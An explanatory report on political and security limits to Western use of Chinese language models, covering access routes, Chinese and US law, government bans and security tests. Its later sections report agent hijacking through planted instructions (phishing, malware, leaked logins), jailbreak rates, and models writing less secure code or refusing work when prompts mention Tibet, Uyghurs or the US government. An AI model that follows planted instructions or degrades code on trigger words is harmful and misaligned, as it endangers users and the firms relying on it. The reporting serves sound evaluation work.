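# Chinese AI models in Western markets: political and security limits on their use in the United States and Europe

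## What Chinese AI models are and how a Western firm can use one

Chinese AI models are large language models, programs that generate text and computer code, made by companies in China. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 that performed nearly as well as the best American systems. Since then Western firms have adopted Chinese models for work from customer support to programming, largely because they are cheap, and Western governments have restricted some of that use on security and political grounds. Some restrictions are legal bans, such as rules that keep a Chinese app off public employees' phones, and others are official warnings. Some firms also avoid Chinese models when no rule requires it. How much the restrictions and security concerns affect a firm depends a good deal on how it accesses the model, because the Chinese company may receive every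 message a user types or no information about the user at all.

### The developers

Five developers come up most often. DeepSeek became known for its models for mathematics and step-by-step reasoning. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, publishes the Qwen family. Other developers had built more than 100,000 models on Qwen by March 2026, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Moonshot AI in Beijing makes Kimi, which is strong at programming and at long tasks that involve using software tools. MiniMax works in the same field and raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong. Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models. US official documents mostly use its older name, Zhipu.

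### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or an API, which lets other software use the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files, and anyone with enough computing power can then use the model however they like, as Webster observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The computing power needed can be substantial, since Moonshot has trained models with a trillion parameters. Developers may also publish the weights after launching a model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered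 Governance of Open Weight Models*.

People often call these models open source, and users can run, alter and test them, but the developers usually keep the training data private.

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Suppliers bill it by the token, which is roughly three quarters of an English word. In June 2026 DeepSeek listed its V4 Pro model at $0.435 per million tokens of input and $0.87 per million of output, while OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* (2026). At those prices, 100,000 support chats a day, each with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would cost roughly $170 with DeepSeek and $3,000 with OpenAI. The two models may not do the job equally well, so a fairer comparison uses models of similar quality. Luong compared Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's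 GPT-5.2 for January 2026, when they had the same score on a composite index of benchmarks, and found prices of $1.20 and $4.81 per million tokens. Neither comparison includes what a firm spends on engineering, hosting and compliance review.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, such as a shop's past support chats, to adjust its weights for a task. The result is a derivative model, which its maker may rename. Distillation means training one model to imitate a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek used it to train smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, to imitate the reasoning of its own R1. These models cost less to run. Because distillation requires only a model's answers and not its weights, a developer can also distil a rival's closed model by sending it questions. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of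 doing this to American models.

### Four routes into a Western firm

A furniture shop, for example, might use a language model in its online support chat. A customer writes that her table arrived cracked, gives her name and order number, and asks for a refund. The shop's software sends the model her message, her order history and the refund policy, then shows her the reply. Much of what happens behind the chat window depends on how the shop obtained the model, but the customer sees the same window regardless and will complain to the shop if the reply is wrong.

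If the shop uses the developer's own service, the bundle goes to the Chinese developer's servers, and the developer sees the customer's name, order and complaint. The developer can also replace the model with a new version overnight, raise the price or close the account. If the model promises a refund that the shop never offered, the shop's only recourse is against a company in China. TechRepublic rated this route highest for data exposure and hardest to fit to regulated work.

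With a Western-hosted model, a US or European cloud company downloads the weights, runs them and sells access. The bundle goes to that company, and the developer receives it only if the host passes it on. The host decides which version to run and when to retire it. It is responsible for uptime and for how it handles the data, but it did not train the model. TechRepublic warned that going through an intermediary may leave a customer with less direct accountability from the vendor. Airbnb's support assistant works much this way. It uses customised Qwen models on US-based infrastructure and handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

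With self-hosting, the shop needs no intermediary and runs the downloaded weights on machines it controls. If it isolates those machines properly, the customer's message never leaves the company. The developer cannot switch off the shop's copy, but it will not repair it either, so the shop has to secure the system, install new versions and handle the model's errors without a supplier's help. The licence still applies, and the House Homeland Security Committee noted that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

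A firm can use a derivative of a Chinese model without knowing it. If the shop buys a support product from an American software company that fine-tuned a Chinese model, the customer's message goes to that vendor and to whatever cloud the vendor uses. The vendor can change the product's underlying model at any time. It is responsible for faults under its contract with the shop, though it may know little about how the original developer trained the model. The shop lacks model provenance, the record of which original model a product builds on and who made it. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot base, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the base. In September 2025, 63 percent of newly fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had a Chinese base, according to The Decoder's *China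 captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*.

### Five concerns, and where each one survives

Whether a firm's data reaches China depends on who operates the servers, so a firm can avoid the problem by accessing the model another way. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, the security researcher Assaf Morag advised firms to establish where inference occurs, what data leaves their environment, who runs the infrastructure and how updates arrive.

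Censored or slanted answers are harder to avoid, because training builds the slant into the model's weights and every copy has it. A vendor can weaken the slant with further training. It matters a great deal in a product that summarises the news, but hardly at all in one that handles refund requests.

A model's weights can also contain insecure or hidden behaviour. The model might write code with security holes, follow instructions that an attacker hides in a customer's message, or act differently when a particular phrase appears. Self-hosting does not remove these flaws, and the security researcher Oliver Simonnet told ITPro that it adds work because the firm must secure and maintain the model itself. The possible harm grows with what the model is allowed to do. A support assistant that only drafts replies can embarrass the shop, while one that issues refunds can lose it money.

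A firm that holds its own copy of a model depends little on the developer in the short run. But the copy becomes outdated, and the next version comes from the same developer on whatever terms it then chooses. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judged that Chinese state support had played a substantial part in the success of open-weight models, with no guarantee that this support would continue. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that the dependence comes instead from the paid products that Chinese companies sell around the free weights. That argument applies more to a firm that also buys Chinese cloud services than to one that runs the weights on an American host. The time needed to switch models also varies. DoorDash told the House committees that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger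 system could take up to six months.

Firms that comply with current rules still worry about future sanctions. The precedent is Huawei. American carriers kept buying its cheap network equipment after an official warning in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A firm that adopts a Chinese model risks being told by the US government one day to remove it too.

For the support chat, the concerns and routes combine as follows.

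| Concern | Developer's own service | Western-hosted model | Self-hosting | Derivative in another company's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Survives in full | Largely gone; the host holds the data | Gone, if the firm isolates the system | Depends on where the vendor runs the model |
| Censored or slanted answers | Survives; the developer can also filter replies | Survives in the weights | Survives, but the firm can test and retrain | Survives, perhaps weaker after the vendor's training |
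| Insecure or hidden behaviour | Survives | Survives | Survives, and the firm must do its own security work | Survives, and is harder to check if the origin is unknown |
| Dependence on a supplier | Strong; the developer can change or end the service | Moderate; another host can run the same weights | Weak for the copy, stronger for new versions | Strong towards the vendor, weaker towards the developer |
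| Future sanctions | Strong | Moderate; the host may drop the model | Moderate; a ban on use would still apply | Moderate, and the firm may not see it coming |

### What China's National Intelligence Law requires

Much of the worry about data rests on one statute, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Under Article 14, in China Justice Observer's translation, an intelligence agency "may require any relevant department, organization or citizen" to give the support it needs. Officers with the right papers may question people and examine files (Article 16) and may requisition communications equipment and premises (Article 17). Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen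 days' detention, or prosecution if the act amounts to a crime (Article 28). But Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations.

Article 8 may not offer much protection. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, pointed out that the law never defines "intelligence work", does not distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to help, and gives companies no explicit right to refuse. The drafters deleted "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, leaving "organisations". Tanner saw this as a softening, though perhaps one with little practical effect. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, thinks the drafters deliberately chose a word broad enough to cover every kind of body. On either reading, it would be rash to assume that DeepSeek or Alibaba is exempt.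 Carlsson adds that the 2017 law put existing practice into writing, since the party-state could already make refusal very difficult.

Moving a Chinese developer's servers abroad does not rule out demands from the Chinese state. China's separate Cybersecurity Law covers networks "within the People's Republic of China", in the translation by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, reads that law as making data stored in China accessible to the intelligence services. The Intelligence Law, however, applies to the company, wherever its servers are. Carlsson reads it as covering the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent, so a developer's European branch could receive instructions from head office. It also covers a Western company's branch in China, but not that company's parent abroad.

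If the furniture shop downloads Qwen and hosts it itself, Alibaba has no record of the customer's complaint, so an order to Alibaba would yield nothing about her. The same is true if a Western company hosts the model, provided that no branch in China has access to its customers' data. However, the law's wording is broad enough to cover a request that the developer shape a model's behaviour in training, before publishing it, and downloaded copies would then have that behaviour. This is an inference from the text, not evidence that an agency has made such a request, but it explains why self-hosting addresses the concern about data and not the one about hidden behaviour.

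### What an Entity List entry does

The US Entity List restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names, not purchases from them. It covers organisations that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Anyone who wants to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence from the Commerce Department. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official gazette, added Zhipu and nine related companies on 16 January 2025, on the ground that they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. It set a "presumption of denial", meaning that the department will normally refuse the licence. Zhipu disputed the factual basis and said it already had all the core technology it needed, as Zhang reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist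 Won't Have Big Business Impact* (2025).

So the entry controls what goes to Zhipu. A Western firm that downloads GLM weights from a public site exports nothing, and the notice does not prohibit using models that Zhipu has published. The weights have stayed public since the listing. However, the firm may need an export licence if an engineer sends Zhipu proprietary source code with a bug report or pastes it into Zhipu's own service. Self-hosting avoids that problem as long as nothing goes back to Zhipu.

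Export controls are limited partly by the nature of open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Putting a developer on an export-control list can make it harder for it to buy American chips for its next model, but cannot recall a model it has already released.

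DeepSeek nearly joined Zhipu on the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding it and more than a hundred other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The committee that runs the list can add a firm by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. If DeepSeek had been listed, a firm running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines could have kept doing so, but a firm sending its code to DeepSeek's service would have had to ask its lawyers whether it could continue.

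## 2025: DeepSeek and the first bans outside Europe

### R1 and the reaction to the app

DeepSeek's free chatbot app rose to the top of Apple's and Google's US app stores after the company released R1 in January 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*). Fears of upheaval in the AI industry shook Wall Street, and President Trump spoke of a "wake-up call" for Silicon Valley (AFP, in Telegraph.ng, *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on government devices*). That same month, the US government had put the Chinese developer Zhipu on the Entity List, which limits what Americans may sell to it. R1 raised the separate question of whether Americans should use a Chinese developer's free products.

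People could get R1 as downloadable weights or through the app, and officials reacted first to the app. Running the weights takes powerful computers and a deliberate decision by an IT department, while any civil servant could install the app in a minute and paste in a work document. GZERO Media also pointed out that DeepSeek's privacy policy indicated it could send user data to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company under US sanctions. Governments could also copy earlier restrictions on TikTok, which President Biden had banned from federal devices in December 2022 and Australia had restricted in the same way in April 2023.

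Some analysts also worried about DeepSeek's open weights. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that users could alter the model's safety mechanisms as well as its functions, and that its weak safeguards made it easy for attackers to get harmful answers. Removing the app from civil servants' phones does not reduce that danger, which comes mainly from other people running the model on their own machines.

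### Bans on government devices

Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block on DeepSeek on 30 January. Outside Europe, most bans applied only to government devices and did not restrict private use.

Texas and Taiwan banned DeepSeek around the start of February. Governor Greg Abbott banned DeepSeek and related Chinese apps from Texas state devices, citing data collection and the risk that the Chinese Communist Party would infiltrate critical infrastructure, according to the OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). A ban on apps would not cover downloaded model weights. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* reports that New York, North Carolina and Virginia also banned DeepSeek on state-owned devices that month, but it does not distinguish between the app and the weights. There was no general federal rule yet, but individual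 bodies, including NASA and the US Navy, had blocked DeepSeek by 6 February, according to Fortune (2025).

Taiwan's measure covered many more bodies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs relied on 2019 principles for restricting products that endanger national cybersecurity. These bind central and local agencies, public schools, state-owned enterprises and public venues, including those run by contractors, and the authorities that supervise critical infrastructure must ensure that its operators comply. Taiwanese officials were already forbidden to give confidential or personal information to any generative AI, so the new measure mattered most for other work. The ministry's *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* cites the worry that a Chinese product would send data across the border and leak it. That reasoning would not apply to a copy running on an isolated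 government server, but the ministry made no exception for one. It referred to DeepSeek "products" and did not mention weights.

Australia's ban took effect on the night of 4 February 2025. Stephanie Foster, the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, found that DeepSeek posed an "unacceptable level of security risk" and issued a direction to public servants, politicians and their staff, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. She cited the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the possibility that a foreign government could demand it in ways that conflict with Australian law. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* required agencies to block and remove DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services". The public broadcasters ABC and SBS and the national broadband company were understood to be exempt, according to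 SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices*. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called the approach "country-agnostic", and the department issued a similar direction against the Russian security company Kaspersky less than three weeks later.

The department's summary of the direction does not mention weights, but two states that followed the direction exempted open-source language models. The South Australian Government's ruling sets three conditions: the whole codebase must be open to inspection, the model must run locally on a government system, and the agency must take suitable precautions. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* has the same exemption. An agency in either state could plausibly run R1 on its own servers even though its staff could not open the DeepSeek website, but it would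 first have to decide whether published weights without the training data count as a whole codebase. Using a Western-hosted R1 would be harder to justify, because the model would not be running locally and both states define DeepSeek's products to include anything the company supplies "directly or indirectly".

Victoria let agencies use the DeepSeek app if they needed to, for example in a law-enforcement investigation, but they had to install it on a separate device with no access to official information, use a generic email address, and enter only public information. None of these states restricted the app on private phones, though South Australia told agencies to assess the risk where staff read sensitive files on their own devices.

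The Western Australian Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025) expressly excluded other AI products, so only the state's general AI policy applied to public servants' use of Alibaba's chatbot. According to Cyber Daily, Australia's Department of Home Affairs went beyond directions against single products in October 2025 by creating a Deny List, which agencies must apply to all listed products, including any added later.

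In South Korea, individual ministries restricted DeepSeek before there was any national measure. The trade, foreign and defence ministries acted first, and the environment and gender equality ministries had joined them by 6 February (Seong, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *S. Korea*). The environment ministry registered DeepSeek as a harmful website and blocked access to it, which would not affect model weights stored on a ministry server.

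Restrictions in South Korea then spread beyond government devices. On 17 February, the country's privacy regulator announced that app stores had suspended new downloads of DeepSeek after the company admitted neglecting some of the country's data-protection rules. The service would resume once DeepSeek had fixed this, according to Reuters' *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025). Existing users could keep using the app and the website remained available, though the regulator urged people not to enter personal information, The Asia Business Daily reported. The suspension did not cover the model weights.

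Australia and Taiwan based their bans on what could happen to data in Chinese hands, but South Korea's investigation produced evidence of an actual transfer. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal information, including the text of users' prompts, to a company called Beijing Volcano Engine Technology without consent, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea*. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and said it had meant to improve the user experience. The finding is serious for anyone who typed confidential material into the app, but it does not show that Chinese intelligence requested the data.

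### Microsoft bars the app and sells the model

Companies also had to decide whether to allow DeepSeek's app and its model weights, and Microsoft treated the two differently. It added R1 to its Azure cloud platform shortly after the model became famous. On 8 May 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app or carry it in its own store. Alper reported for Reuters that Smith cited "data going back to China" and answers that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. Shibu noted that this was the first time a Microsoft executive had spoken publicly about the ban.

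Azure fully removes the first problem, since customers' prompts go to Microsoft and not to DeepSeek. People Matters explained the apparent contradiction this way, and added that Microsoft said it had put the model through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations" before offering it. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.)

Hosting a model does not remove a slant in its weights, so Microsoft also had to change R1. Smith told the senators that its engineers had "changed the code" in R1 "to remove the harmful side effects", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, which also reported that the tests looked for security gaps and propaganda. The change could have been anything from further training to a filter placed around the model, and these differ in how thoroughly they remove a slant. It helped only Microsoft's customers. A firm that downloaded DeepSeek's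 original files in February 2025 and hosted them itself got the same data protection but none of Microsoft's corrections.

The app ban also did Microsoft little harm, because its employees had other chatbots, including Microsoft's own. Azure's customers wanted a choice of models and would have found R1 at another host if Microsoft had refused to offer it. Banning the app and hosting R1 were both consistent with taking the risks seriously and with Microsoft's commercial interests, and Smith's testimony is not enough to tell which motive led to them.

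### The federal bills and the defence act

The first proposal in Congress was another app ban. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, wanted DeepSeek off federal devices because the Chinese government could use it for surveillance and misinformation, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. On 7 February they introduced the U.S. Congress' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). It would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules requiring agencies to remove the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The bill exempts police work, national security and security research. It does not appear to cover R1 weights on an agency's own server, since those are neither DeepSeek's app nor a service from High Flyer.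 The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 1121 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

By summer, lawmakers were targeting more than the DeepSeek app. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in both chambers on 25 June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A federal council would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. The wording is broad enough to cover model weights as well as apps, and Qwen and Kimi as well as R1. By June 2026 the House version had not moved beyond its first referral to committee, according to WTFVote's *No Adversarial AI Act*. *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (Rabiega, Laudani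 and Veyet, 2026) reports that seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Department in August 2025 to examine whether Chinese open models put data at risk. It also cites an April 2025 New York Times report that the Trump administration was debating whether to bar all Americans from DeepSeek's services and, as of January 2026, describes the ban as still under discussion.

Congress eventually legislated through the annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). Two of its sections deal with DeepSeek, and they treat the model weights differently.

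Section 6604 covers the intelligence agencies and is similar to the Gottheimer bill. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write rules for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, including those that contractors run, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. The section makes exceptions for national security purposes and research.

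Section 1532, which covers the Pentagon, goes much further. It bans "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, and that includes downloaded weights. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, from anything High Flyer owns, funds or supports, and from companies in which it holds at least 20 percent. The law firm Freshfields thought it notable that Congress had included these connected firms. The Secretary of Defense had 30 days to require removal of the banned AI from the department's systems, and may waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations or mission-critical work.

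Intelligence agencies face different rules depending on whether they are part of the Defense Department. The National Security Agency is, so section 1532 bars it from running R1 on an isolated server without a waiver. Section 6604 requires the Central Intelligence Agency, which is outside the department, only to remove the app or service.

Defence contractors also have to comply, but only in their defence work. If the furniture shop from the previous section also supplies desks to an army base, it may still use R1 to answer private customers' complaints, but not to manage the army's order. Renting R1 through Microsoft's Azure would not change this, because DeepSeek developed the model. It is less clear whether the shop could use software from an American company that fine-tuned R1 for the army's order, because the law does not specify how much further training, if any, turns a DeepSeek model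 into someone else's.

Section 1532 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act is less strict with other Chinese developers than with DeepSeek. For AI from other companies based in China and three other countries, the Secretary must only "consider" issuing guidance to exclude products that he judges a risk to national security. Contractors have to stop using Qwen or Kimi on defence contracts only if he issues that guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* overstates the section by summarising it as a ban on systems from all four countries as well as DeepSeek's.

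Neither section applied to civilian bodies such as the Department of Agriculture, which the Gottheimer bill would have covered. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered a ban on DeepSeek technology in the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The two bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

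## What security tests found in Chinese models

Most of the 2025 bans were based on where DeepSeek sent its users' data and who could demand it. Evidence about how the models behave came later, mainly from a US government testing centre, a security company and a defence contractor. Their results concern two separate risks. Adopter risk falls on a firm that puts a Chinese model into its own products, where the model might, for example, write insecure code or follow a stranger's instructions. Misuse risk falls on everyone, because attackers can use a capable model too. The furniture shop can avoid the adopter risk by picking a different model, but this does not reduce the misuse risk, because attackers can still use their own downloaded copies.

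### DeepSeek in September 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models, and it published its results on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) to test three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

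The widest gaps between the DeepSeek and US models were in security. In a simulated environment, CAISI tried to hijack agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email, by planting instructions to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those running on US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

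Hijacking is a risk to the business that adopts a model, and is most serious when the assistant can issue refunds on its own. Jailbreaking is mostly a misuse risk and matters less to a shop whose customers want to ask about tables.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports 5 percent for V3.1 in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the US models.

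The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark, solving over 20 percent more of the software-engineering and hacking tasks. A smaller American model, GPT-5 mini according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), matched V3.1's performance for 35 percent less on average. A model with a low price per token can still cost more per finished task if it uses more tokens.

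Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the results as showing that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of his department, and it tested only three models from one Chinese company, so his conclusion goes well beyond the results. The hijacking and jailbreaking figures also combine the four American models. Of the four, only gpt-oss has open weights, so it is the one a firm would consider running on its own machines. The combined figures don't show whether gpt-oss resists hijacking better than R1-0528 does.

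### CrowdStrike's study of politics and code

Earlier tests had mostly asked DeepSeek's models about politics directly. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether political words could affect ordinary programming. Researchers at the American security company wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a firm gives a model before any user types. The versions included instructions to write code for a financial institution based in Tibet, for a cybersecurity company in Taiwan, and for nobody in particular. The researchers ran every task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

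A second language model graded the security of each program from 1 to 5. A human analyst graded 85 of the programs as a check, and the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. The team ran R1's published weights directly, so any filters on DeepSeek's own app could not have affected the results.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt contained no political or other details, and 27.2 percent of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, though the increase from 19 to 27.2 percent is 43 percent. Of the 250 programs written for the Tibet prompt, 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate.

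The worst result among 121 versions is partly due to chance, so the pattern across versions is better evidence. Mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all subjects Beijing treats as sensitive, each made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. It built one that looked finished but left its administration page open to anyone, and every repeat of the test produced severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws.

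R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. Its visible reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. Because the researchers ran the model's weights without added filters, the refusals must come from training.

CrowdStrike compared R1 with two Western open-weight models, and without trigger words neither the DeepSeek nor the Western models were consistently better. The 70-billion-parameter Western model wrote vulnerable code more often than a DeepSeek model of the same size, while a newer 120-billion-parameter Western model did so less often than the full R1. The smaller DeepSeek model, a distilled version of R1 built on Meta's Llama, often showed the political effect more strongly than R1 did. The American base model had apparently picked up the fault through distillation,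 so a firm that checks only where its base model came from could miss it.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek set out to produce insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then affect unrelated work. This would be a case of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike offers this explanation as a guess, and its study did not test it. The published results concern R1, a model from January 2025, and do not establish that Qwen or Kimi share the fault.

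### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Over the following months CAISI tested newer Chinese models, but it did not always repeat the security tests. Its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption. CAISI found the model modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 but behind GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56 percent of the problems on one software repair benchmark, compared with 43 percent for gpt-oss. On one of the two hacking benchmarks, gpt-oss scored 49.5 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 percent.

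The censorship results depended heavily on language. When CAISI asked its political questions in Chinese, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528. The figure was 7 percent in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these numbers cannot be compared with the earlier ones. A firm that tested Kimi only in English would therefore underestimate how often it agrees with the party's talking points when answering customers in Chinese.

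CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, reversed the earlier finding on cost. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI used a price of $3.48 per million output tokens. By June, DeepSeek listed a price of $0.87, a quarter of that, so V4 Pro's cost advantage had probably grown.

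CAISI estimated that V4 Pro's performance was about eight months behind the American frontier, while on DeepSeek's own benchmarks it was roughly level with models two months old. CAISI's benchmarks are the better guide because it committed to them before seeing the results and included tests that developers could not easily have trained on. CAISI reported no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship in this evaluation, so the 2025 security figures for DeepSeek cannot be assumed to apply to V4.

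### Booz Allen's test of government code

In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to the US government, took up CrowdStrike's question with newer models. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The design closely resembles CrowdStrike's, including the basic system prompt and the Tibetan financial institution, but adds American customers such as a federal agency. The study is only a partial replication because it does not check CrowdStrike's original result for R1.

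Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose the most, by 130 percent, when the prompt described the user as working for the US government. The scores of MiniMax and DeepSeek rose by 20 percent or less, and Kimi's did not change. Claude's fell by 18 percent, meaning its code became safer. Qwen accounts for most of the effect behind Booz Allen's headline that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for the US government, and Kimi, one of the four Chinese models tested, showed no such effect.

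The study also tested refusals by asking models to build tools for US agencies in two versions, one concerning China and the other Russia. For example, one prompt asked for a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group, and its pair asked for a tool to detect a Russian one. The pairing is useful because general caution about government work would not explain why a model refused only the China version. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* states that every Chinese model always refused the China version and always accepted the Russia version. That cannot be true, because the study's chart shows no model with an average refusal rate above 80 percent. The Chinese models may still refuse the China version more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

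There are other reasons to treat Booz Allen's results with caution. Because of refusals, it could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. It compared four open or low-cost Chinese models with a single expensive, closed American one, so the test cannot separate the effect of Chinese origin from that of price or openness. Including an American open-weight model would have helped. Booz Allen also sells the testing it recommends. It wants a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure, but acknowledges that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

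### GLM-5.2 and the gap between open and closed models

CAISI tested security again with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in an assessment that NIST (2026) released on 17 July 2026. The results were much better than DeepSeek's had been. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, hidden in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept improving its attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one type of task, with five runs.

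In tests of misuse, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. It never refused, however, in ten longer exercises that asked it to develop a working attack on software without stating a criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

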